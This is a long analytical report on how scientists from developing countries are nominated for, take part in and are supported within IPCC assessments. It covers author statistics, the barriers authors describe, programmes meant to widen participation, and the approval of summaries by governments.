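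A Bureau that wants every region on every chapter will give better odds to nominees from regions with few candidates. The figures don't measure the quality of the nominees, so they can't show whether this lowered the standard. They do suggest that African scientists have trouble getting nominated, while Asia has plenty of nominees but its share falls at selection. Asia has more than half of the world's population, but it has 18 per cent of AR7's authors and Europe has 29 per cent.

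The Bureau can also change the balance quickly when it wants to. In May 2010, Bureau members complained that the proposed AR5 teams had too few women and too few experts from developing countries. The Working Groups returned the next afternoon with revised lists, which members found "much more balanced". The Working Groups must have drawn largely on names they already had, since they made the changes overnight.

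### The American withdrawal

The United States announced its withdrawal only after the Bureau had appointed the AR7 authors, but the Trump administration had already disrupted the government's usual process for nominating authors. In February 2025, shortly before the call for nominations, it kept American delegates away from the IPCC meeting in Hangzhou and, according to a report that Tandon cites, ordered federal climate scientists to stop work on the assessment.

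The number of American authors fell, though not drastically, from 74 in AR6, when the US had the most of any country, to 55 in AR7, second to Britain's 59. Scientists could still be nominated through observer organisations, and nominations from the region that includes the US, Canada, Central America and the Caribbean held up fairly well. From AR6 to AR7, they fell from 140 to 123 for Working Group I and rose from 189 to 247 for Working Group II.

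Much more of the loss was at federal agencies. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has supplied more IPCC authors than any other institution. It had eight in AR6 but has only one in AR7, who is listed as having retired at the end of April 2025. The other American authors have continued without government backing, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*.

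The drop in American authors explains little of the South's record share in AR7. If the IPCC had added 19 Americans to the present team, the South's share by institution would be 41 per cent instead of 42. If those 19 had replaced Southern authors, it would be 39 per cent, still slightly above its share in AR6.

### Income, population, language and education

*Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) is the main statistical study of why some countries have so many more authors than others. It covers the first four assessments, from 1990 to 2007. Europe and North America supplied about three quarters of the 4,394 authors, and 45 per cent of the world's countries had never had an author. Tandon's tables list only about 1,600 authors and review editors for the same four reports, so the larger total probably includes contributing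 authors.

Ho-Lem and colleagues then used negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts in which many countries have no authors and a few have hundreds. A model of this kind usually has the form

log(expected number of authors) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a characteristic of the country and each b is a weight estimated from the data. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, each characteristic multiplies the expected count instead of adding to it. Four characteristics were statistically significant: income per head, population, the level of tertiary education and whether the country is English-speaking.

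The first three are expected if authorship follows scientific capacity, because rich, populous countries with many graduates have more climate scientists. For language, among countries outside Annex I (the UN climate treaty's list of industrialised states), English-speaking countries had 2.5 times the participation of similar countries that were not English-speaking.

English-speaking developing countries may have an advantage in IPCC authorship because the IPCC works in English and mostly cites research in English. They are also mostly former British colonies, and their universities often have old ties to British and American ones. Those ties could lead to joint papers, doctorates abroad and invitations to join a chapter. A regression on national totals cannot separate the effect of fluency from that of connections. Translation and editing should help if fluency is the barrier, but they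 would do little about a lack of connections.

Africa had more authors than its population and economic circumstances would predict, and Asia and South America had fewer. The small island states of Oceania were the most under-represented. The results for Africa and Asia fit the selection rates in AR5 and AR7, and the most likely reason is that the IPCC was already balancing authors by region. Capacity therefore explains much of who writes the reports, but the IPCC's choices also matter.

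The study's data stop in 2007, when Working Group I had far fewer authors from developing countries than it has now. The language gap may have narrowed since, but nobody seems to have repeated the analysis for AR7.

Capacity also affects selection through publication records. During the AR6 selection, staff of Working Groups I and II compiled candidates' citation measures, including the h-index. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each, so the measure favours people with long careers at well-funded universities. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, named relevant peer-reviewed publications as the most important factor for candidates from developing countries in its advice on AR7 nominations. Izidine Pinto, a Mozambican lead author in AR6, told Tandon that this is a barrier for African scientists, who are less likely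 to publish in peer-reviewed journals.

Yet African nominees succeed more often than European ones. Citation measures may affect which Africans the Bureau chooses more than how many it chooses. They may also discourage people with short publication lists from applying at all.

### Training and co-authorship

Emilio La Rovere, a Brazilian climate scientist whom Tandon interviewed, works at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro and took part in the IPCC's second, third and fourth assessments. Any of the counts would class him as a Southern author, but he took his PhD in France and first became involved in climate research through French colleagues.

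Corbera and colleagues examined such connections for the entire AR5 team of Working Group III, of which Corbera had been a member. They traced where the authors had studied and worked, and which of them had published together. The authors had most commonly trained at American and British institutions. Only a small number of them wrote together regularly. European authors often published with colleagues from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, while Americans more often published with each other. Most of the team came from economics, engineering and the natural sciences, and hardly anyone came from the humanities.

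Working Group III had the highest share of authors from developing countries of the three AR5 teams, at 46 per cent. Corbera and colleagues concluded that wider geographical participation may do less to widen the range of views than people had assumed. For example, an economist from Delhi and one from Berlin who both trained in the same American department may build similar models and regard the same questions as settled.

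Authors who trained abroad or published together may also disagree about a great deal. A doctorate from abroad is better evidence of what somebody learned than of what they came to believe or which problems they later chose to work on. The Brazilian scientists in Lahsen's research did not always share the outlook of their international networks. Two people who publish together may share an outlook, or one may have needed the other's data, and readers cannot tell from the paper who persuaded whom. To find out whether the network narrowed the report, someone would have to compare the chapters with the literature available to the authors and look for omissions.

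The same applies to head counts, which measure access rather than active participation. In *Adverse Climate*, IPCC authors warn against "celebrating diversity statistics while power structures remain unchanged". Debra Roberts, who co-chaired Working Group II in AR6, told Tandon of a noticeable drop-off during that cycle among authors under the most pressure and with the fewest resources, often people from the South. The IPCC's AR6 percentages date from the selection of the teams in early 2018, before this drop-off.

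## What authors from developing countries report from inside assessments

Researchers have interviewed IPCC authors, sent them questionnaires and sat in on their meetings to learn who stopped contributing and why, since author lists don't record this. Some authors have also published their own accounts. Most of this evidence concerns AR6.

### The witnesses

*Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024) gives the fullest account. Its research team attended twelve lead author meetings, week-long gatherings where chapter teams plan and draft their text, and conducted more than 200 interviews. They were the first research observers the IPCC had admitted to these meetings. The IPCC gave them no official access to the chapters' writing sessions, but some chapters let them in.

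The best source for comparing authors from developed and developing countries is a questionnaire that Working Group I sent to its 234 authors and review editors in 2022. *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) reports 152 replies and tests whether the two sets of authors answered differently. People from developing countries made up about 41 per cent of the group but only 34 per cent of those who replied. Africans made up 9 per cent of the group and 3 per cent of the replies, which is four or five people. Those who had dropped out were the least likely to answer. The survey was written by the group's co-chairs and support staff, who had run the process it asked about. O'Reilly and Vardy advised on the questions, so the survey is not fully independent of their study.

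*Adverse Climate* is an essay built on personal narratives, mostly from Working Group II. According to the accompanying *FAQs*, its 21 authors come from about 20 countries, and Shobha Maharaj, who works on small islands and is a coordinating lead author for AR7, led the effort from the South. Maharaj had already reflected on AR6 with a fellow author, Martina Angela Caretta, in *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion* (Caretta and Maharaj, 2024), which argues the point in its title. Since Maharaj helped write both pieces, they do not independently confirm each other.

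People who volunteer for such an essay probably had worse experiences than most. But the *FAQs* describe speaking out as a personal risk, so others with similar experiences may have kept quiet. Such testimony can establish that something happened, and often how, but not how many authors it happened to.

### Unpaid time

Chioma Daisy Onyige, a Nigerian professor who wrote for AR6, says in IPCC Working Group II's *IPCC update #10* that the full scope of the role "becomes clear only through firsthand experience". O'Reilly and colleagues found that some authors in the United States and Europe get a lighter teaching load while they write, but many universities elsewhere cannot spare the staff. Many authors in developed countries, especially those running a chapter, also have a paid assistant to compile literature and manage references.

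The rewards for lead authorship also differ between countries. Biermann's study of India suggested that funding agencies there valued it less than North American and European governments did. In Brazil, according to Lahsen, lead authorship brought prestige and could lead to lucrative consulting work. Scientists whose employers give no credit for writing a chapter have to take time from work that does count.

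In research from 2010, Yamineva found that the Working Groups had recruited authors from developing countries at the start of a cycle and then lost some of them as the demands on their time grew. But Northern authors also fail to do their work. One coordinating lead author complained to O'Reilly and colleagues that well-known scientists left the work to their postdocs and that others on the chapter did nothing. Some American authors had no support either. Patrick Gonzalez, a US National Park Service scientist, paid his own travel costs after the Trump administration refused to. Nearly everyone therefore complains about heavy unpaid work, and Northern and Southern authors differ mainly in how much help they get with it.

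When lead authors drop out, contributing authors often take over their work. The IPCC usually tries to replace someone who formally leaves with a person of similar expertise from the same region, but Connors and colleagues acknowledge that it has little established practice for authors who "disappear". Chapter teams find contributing authors through their own contacts. In Working Group I, 53 per cent of contributing authors were European and 2 per cent were African, while the appointed team was 39 per cent European and 9 per cent African. If a chapter loses an African lead author and contributing authors informally take over the work, the chapter will therefore probably become more European, but the official percentages will stay the same.

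### Journals and internet connections

Some authors from developing countries lack access to the papers they need to assess. Yamina Saheb, a French-Algerian energy analyst, told The Intercept in *How Scientists From the “Global South” Are Sidelined at the IPCC* that many colleagues could not afford Scopus and Web of Science, the two main databases for searching the scientific literature. One American university paid an estimated $140,000 a year for Scopus and more than $212,000 for Web of Science. Yamineva also listed limited access to journals among the obstacles for authors in developing countries, along with slow, expensive internet and poor telephone lines.

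The Working Group I survey is less clear. The IPCC offered authors from developing countries a library service, but only 3 per cent of those who answered the question had used it. Most said their own institutions gave them enough access. Others said the service was hard to use or lacked the journals they needed, and one European lead author reported that colleagues had had "severe problems accessing the literature". The survey received so few replies from Africa that it cannot show how common those problems were among the authors most likely to have them.

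The evidence on internet connections is stronger, because the pandemic moved every author's meetings online at once. Julia Steinberger, an ecological economist in Lausanne who also wrote for AR6, told The Intercept that some researchers broke lockdown rules to reach their offices because their home connections could not handle a video call. She said others were "cut off from the process altogether". An African author told O'Reilly and colleagues that she had no wifi at home during lockdown and joined on her phone, buying more data every other day. The connection was often so bad that she could listen but not speak.

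Connors and colleagues asked authors whether working online had brought any benefits worth keeping. Among those who answered yes or no, 89 per cent of authors from developed countries and 66 per cent of authors from developing countries said yes. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and this is one of the few cases where a survey confirms what individual authors describe. It is unclear how much of the difference would remain without a pandemic, because some authors were ill or bereaved and many were confined to homes they had never meant to work from.

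### Visas and hotels

Meeting in person avoids the connection problem, but getting a visa can be difficult. The author who relied on her phone had earlier missed a meeting in Delhi. Her state had no embassies, so applying for a visa required a flight to another city. A colleague from her university got an Indian visa but could not board his connecting flight in Frankfurt because he had no transit visa. She told O'Reilly and colleagues that missing the Delhi meeting made it hard to catch up with her chapter's writing.

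The IPCC gives authors attending its meetings a list of places to stay, and those on small budgets sometimes choose somewhere cheaper and farther away. They then miss the breakfasts and late evenings in the hotel bar where their colleagues settle questions informally. Parents of young children miss many of the same conversations. Only one AR6 lead author meeting, in Faro, Portugal, had childcare on site.

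Even so, authors from developing countries were more likely than other authors to want some activities held in person, including work across Working Groups and training for coordinating lead authors. They evidently preferred difficult travel to a bad internet connection. However, the survey would have missed some of those who never got a visa.

### Arguing in English

IPCC authors have to debate in English as well as write in it. A woman from South America, whose third language was English, told O'Reilly and colleagues that she was very young when she joined and struggled for words in a group dominated by men and senior people. When a discussion becomes heated and fast, less fluent speakers have trouble following it and seldom interrupt.

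In some chapters, authors who disliked speaking in meetings sent their views in writing instead. One coordinating lead author, an expert from a developing country, talked to quieter colleagues one to one and found that they had good ideas they had not raised in the group. These measures take little effort, but whether they are used depends on who runs the chapter.

Some respondents to a survey that an IPCC task group on gender sent to more than 1,500 authors reported the same problem. Liverman and colleagues published the results in 2022, and O'Reilly and colleagues quote them. Several respondents said they had been "brushed aside", or had seen this happen to colleagues, for poor English or for their youth, race, gender or country. These responses match the interviews, but they don't show how often this happens.

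Outside the IPCC, *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap* (2025) used a survey of 908 environmental scientists to measure the disadvantage of working in a second language. Women from low-income countries who were non-native English speakers had published up to 70 per cent fewer English-language papers than men from high-income countries who were native speakers. The gap narrowed when the count included papers in other languages, so some of these scientists are evidently publishing work that an English-language search will miss.

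### A thin local literature

Working Group I's AR6 report cites roughly 13,500 works, of which about eleven are not in English. A fifth of the authors who answered the survey question said their chapter had considered literature in other languages, and those who worked on regional chapters were more likely to say so, but little of that literature was cited. Not all authors outside the English-speaking world see this as a failing; one lead author from Asia thought the IPCC should keep to English-language studies in well-known journals.

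Often the research does not exist in any language. Overland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that funders spent about $620 million on climate research related to Africa between 1990 and 2020, or some $20 million a year. Most of the money came from the United States, Britain and the European Union, whose priorities largely determined what researchers studied.

The same problem affects Working Group III, which relies heavily on integrated assessment models, large computer models that combine the economy, energy and land use to work out how the world might cut its emissions. The Intercept lists eight institutions that control this modelling, all of them in rich countries or the European Union. Saheb, who works on buildings, objected to the resulting scenarios' assumptions about housing. They assume that floor space per person will grow from about 60 square metres to 65 by 2050 in North America,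 but only from below 10 to just above 10 in Africa.

Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, addressed this complaint in African Arguments' *We’re not quite there yet* (2024). He said that the IPCC assesses published scenarios but does not produce them, and that the lack of convergence between rich and poor countries comes mostly from modellers' assumptions. On the broader shortage of Southern research, he said that steering the world's science was beyond the IPCC's "mandate and capacity". This is a fair account of the IPCC's powers, but it also means that a Southern author appointed to a chapter on scenarios has to assess futures that other people chose. It is unclear whether modellers in the South would choose very different ones, since they too would need funders and would probably learn modelling from the existing groups.

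### Standing within the chapter team

At the first Working Group I meeting for AR6, a scientist complained that nobody on his chapter knew a certain topic. An early-career colleague told him it was her specialty, and he grilled her about who had supervised her. She complained to a co-chair, who raised the matter at once in front of nearly 200 authors, and the support unit hired trainers in inclusive communication for the next two meetings. An author from the South told O'Reilly and colleagues that the training helped her or his group of non-native speakers find the confidence to speak. Others pointed out that it was voluntary and that those who most needed it stayed away. The scientist who had grilled his colleague said that authors should "learn to be adults", and left the IPCC after that first meeting.

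That incident involved ranking people by age and academic pedigree, and many authors from developing countries face the same kind of ranking. One interviewee said that in the IPCC "if you do not have a good affiliation, you are nothing". People who work outside research get similar treatment. *Science for implementation* (2022) found that 90 of AR5's 818 authors worked for employers such as consultancies, development banks and governments, and that these practitioners made up a larger share of authors from the South than from the North, especially among those from Africa.

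Poor English and a little-known employer don't explain every case. In Gay-Antaki and Liverman's 2018 survey of women who had written for the IPCC, an African author described herself as fluent, confident and as qualified as her colleagues, but said they never listened to her. Nationality and gender are hard to separate in such accounts. On several questions in the IPCC's own analysis, men and women differed most in Latin America and the Caribbean, where women were three to more than eight times as likely as men to report a problem with gender balance or bias, a difference that wouldn't show up in a count of authors by region.

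Some participants explain the low standing of Southern authors differently. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, reviewed the IPCC. One coordinating lead author told the council that half the lead authors on a chapter of the fourth report had not been competent, and blamed "politically correct appointments". A lead author from a developing country said that colleagues had been welcoming, but that the team's members from developing countries, including the respondent, had been out of their depth.

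*Adverse Climate* rejects this kind of explanation as a "meritocracy myth" in which privileged scientists take credit for advantages they did not earn. That may be true of how people gained their expertise, but it doesn't show whether a particular author could do the job. Both explanations are probably right about some chapters, but outsiders can't easily tell which applies, because the text will contain little from either an author whom colleagues ignore or one with little to offer. An experiment like Crippa and Bayer's could help distinguish them by showing IPCC authors the same draft passage under the names of different universities.

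The IPCC's leaders have conceded much of the complaint. Connors and colleagues, two of whom were co-chairs of Working Group I, write that such barriers have stopped some authors from contributing fully. Skea told African Arguments that the "quality of participation in meetings" was now a priority. In Eco-Business' *Climate science struggles with ‘blind spots’ in developing nations*, Roberts pointed to the diversity training on offer. The IPCC's media office did not reply when The Intercept asked how much it had spent helping researchers get online.

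### Indigenous knowledge

Indigenous experts face many of the same obstacles. In The Revelator, an environmental news site, a former Working Group I intern reported that many of them have no institution to pay for journals or travel, and that those without strong English often have to arrange and fund their own translation. The rules of evidence are another obstacle, because what a community knows about its sea ice or forests is often oral, tied to one place and shared among many people, and there may be no publication to cite.

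The IPCC's rules allow grey literature, so The Intercept was wrong to write that the panel accepts only peer-reviewed research. In practice, authors have also drawn on Indigenous and local knowledge, especially in Working Group II, according to an IPCC workshop report (2026).

Moggridge, Pecl and colleagues (2022) called AR6 a historic improvement, because earlier reports had described how climate change affected Indigenous peoples without including what those peoples knew. Yet the Australasian chapter, like most others, had no Indigenous lead authors. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander scholars were contributing authors, who do not attend the lead author meetings. They took part alongside two non-Indigenous lead authors who later worked with them on the University of Queensland's *IPCC Voices Report*. The usual counts by country would not reveal this gap, because Australia is a rich country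 with many IPCC authors.

IIED's *Engaging meaningfully with Indigenous Knowledges to transform IPCC assessments* (2026), a briefing from a London research institute, draws on interviews with nine authors who had worked with Indigenous knowledge in the IPCC or in IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity. They said chapter teams often brought in Indigenous contributors too late to affect the outline, and the few Indigenous climate scholars were overcommitted. Open data was another difficulty, because the IPCC wants the evidence behind its reports to be public, while a community may want to decide who can use what it knows. Some AR6 lead authors got around the rules by publishing a compendium of Indigenous and local knowledge outside the IPCC, with the contributors' consent and under their names, and then citing it.

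The interviewees disagree with more conventional scientists about what counts as checking knowledge. IIED holds that AR6 set a precedent under which Indigenous knowledge needs no validation by Western science, and *Adverse Climate* objects that other forms of knowledge are often accepted only after scientists have verified them. But assessment authors have to tell governments how sure they are, and readers cannot judge a claim without knowing how it was established. Communities have their own ways of testing what they know, which a chapter could describe. This would be fairly easy for the date river ice broke up each spring and much harder for knowledge that a community does not want outsiders to examine. All nine interviewees had already worked with Indigenous knowledge, so the briefing gives little sense of how sceptical authors would answer.

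IIED reports that AR7 is the first IPCC assessment to have Indigenous scientists as lead authors and coordinating lead authors, and that they are serving in all three Working Groups.

### Whether the reports would have been different

O'Reilly and colleagues, who saw more of the process than any other outsiders, conclude that the final text often over-represented the views of established white men from Europe and America, while authors with less standing were more likely to give up pushing for theirs. One author told the team that most key contributors to the Summary for Policymakers were European or American, and a lead author from the South-West Pacific region said in Working Group I's survey that Western European voices had dominated the summary's drafting.

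These are judgements about who spoke and who wrote. None of these studies follows particular passages from the first draft to the published chapter and records who proposed them, who cut them and why, which would be necessary to show that the content suffered. Where authors felt ignored, the report might have read much the same if their colleagues had listened, especially on the physical science, or it might have left out evidence that nobody else on the team knew about.

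One change in AR6 was to treat Indigenous knowledge and local knowledge as separate categories, which matters because Indigenous peoples hold collective rights that other local communities may not. According to IIED, the Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents Inuit across the Arctic, was key to securing the distinction. The council submitted review comments, wrote letters to the IPCC and approached government delegations directly. It did this as an observer organisation, without needing a seat on a chapter team.

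## Programmes meant to widen IPCC authorship and their results

The IPCC and its funders have had programmes to address most of the obstacles that authors describe. Their records show fairly clearly how much they spent and how many people took part, but contain much less about what happened afterwards.

### Paying for travel

According to the IPCC (2026), its secretariat arranged trips for 454 people to nine meetings and events between October 2025 and mid-March 2026, not counting sessions of the panel and its Bureau. When the author teams for all three AR7 reports met in Paris in December 2025, the Trust Fund paid for 251 of the 700 people who attended. About 341 of AR7's authors and editors come from developing countries and economies in transition, so the fund brought at most about three quarters of them to Paris. Governments or employers presumably paid for most of the rest, though some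 may have joined online or stayed at home.

These figures measure attendance. The best sign that travel money also affects who becomes an author is that developing countries' share of the Working Group II team rose between AR6 and AR7, when the group asked the fund for extra trips. Other things changed between the two cycles, including the nominations, so the extra trips probably explain only part of the rise.

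Travel money also has to arrive in time. The secretariat must create or update an accounting record for most of the people it funds, which takes about two weeks per person, and must submit travel requests 21 days ahead. In December 2025 it was preparing for 15 meetings with more than 1,000 funded participants in total. Delays are likely to be worst for authors who need a confirmed trip before they can apply for a visa.

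In September 2025, the 114 participants at an IPCC meeting on gender, diversity and inclusion discussed who should get the funding. The draft recommendations, which the IPCC published in March 2026, call for a review of the list of eligible countries, because many countries on it are now richer than several that are not. They also raise the question of whether eligibility should depend on citizenship or residence, since current practice may send some of the funding to institutions in the North. The answer could affect the fifty or more AR7 authors who are citizens of Southern countries but work in Northern ones.

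The fund spent about 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025 and received 3.8 million. The secretariat projected that the fund would run out before the end of AR7 unless contributions rose. Governments have since agreed a 2027 budget, but it only authorises spending and raises no money. The IPCC (2026) reports that its chair, Jim Skea, told governments in October 2025 that predictable funding over several years keeps developing countries taking part. If the fund ran out, many authors whose governments cannot pay for their travel would be unable to continue.

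### Journals and assistants

The Trust Fund does not give authors access to journals their universities don't subscribe to. For AR7, Skea's office has asked publishers to provide access. The office's scientific adviser analysed the citations in AR6 and found that four publishing groups accounted for two thirds of the journal references, and Elsevier alone for almost a quarter. The IPCC (2025) reported that the publishers' trade association was considering a scheme like the one that opened up COVID-19 research.

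By March 2026, Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and two American scientific societies had agreed to take part. Together they had published about 65 per cent of the literature cited in AR6, according to the IPCC (2026). The practical details were still unsettled, although the IPCC had opened its review of the earliest AR7 drafts on 23 February. Some authors had access sooner, because the two societies had agreed to provide it through 2028 and Utrecht University had given it to authors from developing countries working on the special report on cities. Others probably wrote their first drafts without access to the largest publishers' journals.

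The 65 per cent figure also covers only the research that AR6 authors found and cited, so it doesn't measure how much they missed. The agreements may not address Yamina Saheb's complaint, which was about the databases researchers use to find papers. Very few people used the library service in AR6, so the IPCC would need to count how many AR7 authors log in, and how often, before calling the agreements a success.

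Authors need time to read journals as well as access to them. Chapter scientists give chapter teams technical help and coordinate their work. Wellcome, a British charitable foundation that funds health research, is funding 57 early-career researchers from developing countries and economies in transition to fill this role. The International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP), in Trieste, runs the scheme with the InterAcademy Partnership. According to ICTP's *Global Climate Excellence*, the funding covers stipends, equipment, computing and travel over four years. The chapter scientists come from 28 countries; 49 per cent are from Asia, 28 per cent are from Africa, and 53 per cent are women.

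The scheme pays for chapter scientists' working time, while the Trust Fund does not pay for anyone's. It is meant to help coordinating lead authors from developing countries, who have often lacked the paid assistants that many of their Northern colleagues have. These coordinating lead authors helped choose the chapter scientists, so the help should be more likely to suit the chapter.

More than 5,000 people applied for the 57 posts, well above the number of AR7 author nominations worldwide, so young scientists in these countries are evidently interested. ICTP reports that several coordinating lead authors were impressed by the applications and found it hard to draw up a shortlist. It also expects that some chapter scientists could become lead authors of later reports, but nobody can check that until the IPCC appoints authors for its eighth assessment. It will be easier to find out whether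 the scheme helps AR7 itself, by asking coordinating lead authors with and without an assistant how they spent their time and whether they stayed to the end.

### Leadership and training

The AR7 co-chairs from developing countries are Xiaoye Zhang of China, Winston Chow of Singapore and Joy Pereira of Malaysia. None comes from Africa, Latin America or a low-income country, and Singapore is richer per head than the Netherlands, the home of Chow's co-chair, Bart van den Hurk. Pairing co-chairs guarantees that one of them comes from a country classed as developing, but not that either has worked at a poorly funded university.

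Nobody can measure the effect of pairing co-chairs by comparing the three Working Groups, because all three do it. The location of the support units should be easier to study, since the AR7 units divide their staff between countries in different ways. The secretariat's list of recent agreements includes one with the National University of Malaysia to support Working Group III's unit, and the loss of NASA's contract for the American staff may have made the Malaysian office more important. The effect of location depends on how the offices share the work. If the satellite office arranges travel while the main office writes the guidance and edits the drafts, moving a few posts to Asia will do little about the dominance that Hughes and colleagues described.

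The IPCC is also trying to change how people behave in meetings. In October 2025, it gave the consulting firm Ernst & Young a three-year contract to provide training in gender, diversity, equity and inclusivity. The trainers held an introductory session at the Paris meeting that December and another for coordinating lead authors of the cities report in Oslo in January. In February, 46 people attended a session for Bureau members and staff, 16 of them online. Training the people who run chapters makes sense because they decide who speaks and who drafts. Training during AR6 was voluntary, and some of the authors who most needed it did not attend.

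The February training session had questionnaires before and after it, which can show whether participants found it useful but not whether they now run meetings differently. The draft recommendations from the September meeting suggest better measures, such as having staff monitor how long each participant speaks and send anonymous surveys after every meeting. If Working Groups did this before and after training their coordinating lead authors, they could see whether quieter members spoke more. They would still have to look at the drafts to find out whether that affected the text.

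Another recommendation, which would cost very little, is to extend the IPCC's guidelines on balance to contributing authors, who were disproportionately European in Working Group I's part of AR6.

Simple briefings may help too. A week before the Paris meeting, Ladislaus Chang'a, an IPCC vice-chair from Tanzania, held a webinar for AR7's African authors. Sixty took part, more than half of the total.

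### Scholarships from the Nobel prize

The IPCC used its money from the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize to start a scholarship fund for young scientists from developing countries. The IPCC (2015) expected the scholars to contribute to its assessments by adding research and expertise in regions with few studies or experts. The IPCC's *Scholarship Programme* page lists 112 awards in seven rounds since 2011, though a few students won more than once. For the eighth round, the IPCC offered up to 15,000 euros a year for two years.

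The IPCC's own review of the programme (2016) found that 13 of the first 24 students had not yet graduated. Two years of funding was too short for a doctorate, and in most cases the money ran out before the student finished. The review concluded that the programme was not having its intended impact in these circumstances. It added that the secretariat struggled to track former scholars and that other climate scholarships now supported far more students.

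The graduation figure is less bad than it looks, because many of the 13 students who had not finished may have needed more time. According to the completion dates in the review's annex, seven of the nine first-round students had finished by then, compared with four of the 15 second-round students, who had started their awards only three years earlier. The review's criticism of the two-year limit is more serious, and the limit was still in place for the eighth round.

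The IPCC (2026) notes that 21 of the 24 scholars in the programme's seventh round had submitted final reports, but does not say how many former scholars have become authors. Since the IPCC publishes the names of both scholars and authors, anyone could quickly compare the two lists. At least one scholar seems to have moved into assessment work, as a Bashar Abul from Bangladesh is named among both the seventh round's winners and the new chapter scientists. The IPCC and the World Academy of Sciences planned a workshop for May 2026, fifteen years after the first awards, mainly to explain to former scholars how they could take part in AR7.

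Most of the scholarship money comes from two foundations in Monaco, which make the final choice from a shortlist. Their aims for the programme can therefore differ from the IPCC's. The call for the eighth round encouraged research on climate change in general and on topics such as regenerative viticulture, which is unlikely to be among the most serious gaps in research on the poorest countries.

The prize fund held about 1.7 million Swiss francs in January 2026, almost twice as much as in 2016. Reviewers had rated 98 applicants in the eighth round as very good or excellent, and the fund paid for four of them. It could have paid for about 60 at the full rate, but that would have emptied it, and the IPCC had wanted it to leave a long-term legacy. Governments were worried that no new donations had arrived, but a shortage of money was not the only reason the programme stayed small.

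All eight scholars named in the eighth round's first list were studying outside their own countries, three of them in the United States and three in Brazil. This was partly because the call gave priority to students from the least developed countries and small island states who were studying abroad. Such students may find better supervision and equipment abroad than at home. But if they stay there and become IPCC authors, they will raise the South's share of authors by citizenship but not by institution.

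### Funding research before authorship

An IPCC chapter on a region needs a body of published research. In the 2000s, a project called Assessments of Impacts and Adaptations to Climate Change (AIACC) tried to supply that research. With money from the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, AIACC supported about two dozen studies by teams in Africa, Asia, Latin America and small island states. The teams studied how climate change would affect areas such as farming, water and health, and how people could adapt.

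AIACC could have influenced the IPCC's fourth report (2007) by giving its authors studies to cite and by preparing some AIACC researchers to become authors. Balgis Osman-Elasha, who led the project's study of Sudan, was a lead author of the report's chapter on Africa. This does not show that the project led to her appointment, because AIACC would naturally have picked scientists who were already well regarded. Its effect on the report's content would be easier to trace, by finding the passages that cite AIACC studies and checking whether those passages rested on any other evidence.

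The Degrees Initiative, a non-profit organisation, uses a similar approach for one much-disputed subject: solar radiation modification, or proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. It pays scientists in low- and middle-income countries to study how this could affect their regions. Its *14 Degrees-funded researchers will help to produce the next IPCC climate report* (2025) lists 14 grantees as AR7 authors or review editors, and counts 27 who have worked on IPCC reports at some point.

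These 14 grantees make up about 5 per cent of the AR7 authors and editors at Southern institutions, a large share for a single funder with a narrow subject. But many of them might well have been chosen without a grant. The Degrees Initiative describes its grantees as scientists from other fields, such as hydrology and atmospheric chemistry, who added this research to their existing work. Two of the 14 are vice-chairs of Working Group I, and another, Govindasamy Bala of the Indian Institute of Science, is serving on his third assessment. Comparing the grantees with applicants the organisation narrowly turned down would show much more clearly what the money achieved.

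The grants may matter more for what these scientists can contribute once they are on a team. Four of the 14 are working on the same Working Group I chapter, which covers how the Earth would respond as temperatures stabilise, including after overshooting a target. If that chapter discusses reflecting sunlight, they can draw on their own studies of how it might affect rainfall in their regions, instead of relying on models run for other purposes in Europe or the United States. Their shared funder also has an interest in the subject, so colleagues and reviewers have reason to check how the chapter treats it.

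## How developing-country governments shape IPCC summaries line by line

Governments can influence an IPCC report more directly than scientists can, because they don't need to be appointed to a chapter. When a Working Group finishes its report, any of the 195 member governments can object to any sentence in the Summary for Policymakers. Because the IPCC works by consensus, an objection from Mali formally counts as much as one from Germany. This stage should therefore be developing countries' best chance to correct a Northern slant.

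### How an approval session works

Hughes and colleagues describe approval sessions as five intense days, with the Working Group's co-chairs presiding and the draft's authors there to answer questions. Governments took six days to approve Working Group III's summary for AR5 in Berlin in April 2014. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service with writers in the room, follows that session almost sentence by sentence in its *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The co-chairs came from Germany, Cuba and Mali, and the draft was nearly 40 pages long.

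Staff put a sentence on the screen and the co-chair invites comments. A delegate might call the sentence unclear, question its confidence level, or object that it recommends a policy, which IPCC reports are not supposed to do. The coordinating lead authors explain what they meant and often suggest new wording. If no objections remain, the co-chair declares the sentence approved and moves to the next.

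When an argument drags on, the co-chair sends the delegates who care most about it to settle it with the authors in a side meeting. Some side meetings are brief huddles, and others are contact groups, which have appointed chairs and can meet for days. At the Berlin session, Austria and Mexico chaired a contact group on the summary's second section from Monday to Thursday. The full meeting must approve whatever a side group agrees.

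The authors can refuse wording that the chapters don't support, whoever proposes it. The United States wanted a sentence saying that gases other than carbon dioxide made up about a quarter of cumulative emissions since 1970. An author replied that researchers had not calculated cumulative totals for those gases to the same degree. The United States got a sentence about annual emissions instead.

This power also limits what a government can gain by changing the terms of a comparison. The draft attributed 80 per cent of the growth in emissions between 2000 and 2010 to burning fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia, supported by Venezuela, Egypt, Sierra Leone and others, wanted the sentence to cover the four decades from 1970, and remarked that this would lower the share. The final sentence attributes about 78 per cent of the growth over those four decades to fossil fuels and industrial processes, and gives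 a similar percentage for 2000 to 2010.

However, the authors cannot insist on a sentence. The meeting doesn't vote, so if a government keeps objecting to a passage, the meeting can reword it, record the disagreement or delete it. Governments accept the chapters and the longer Technical Summary as a whole rather than line by line, and deleting a passage from the Summary for Policymakers doesn't change the findings in the chapters.

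### Who attends and who speaks

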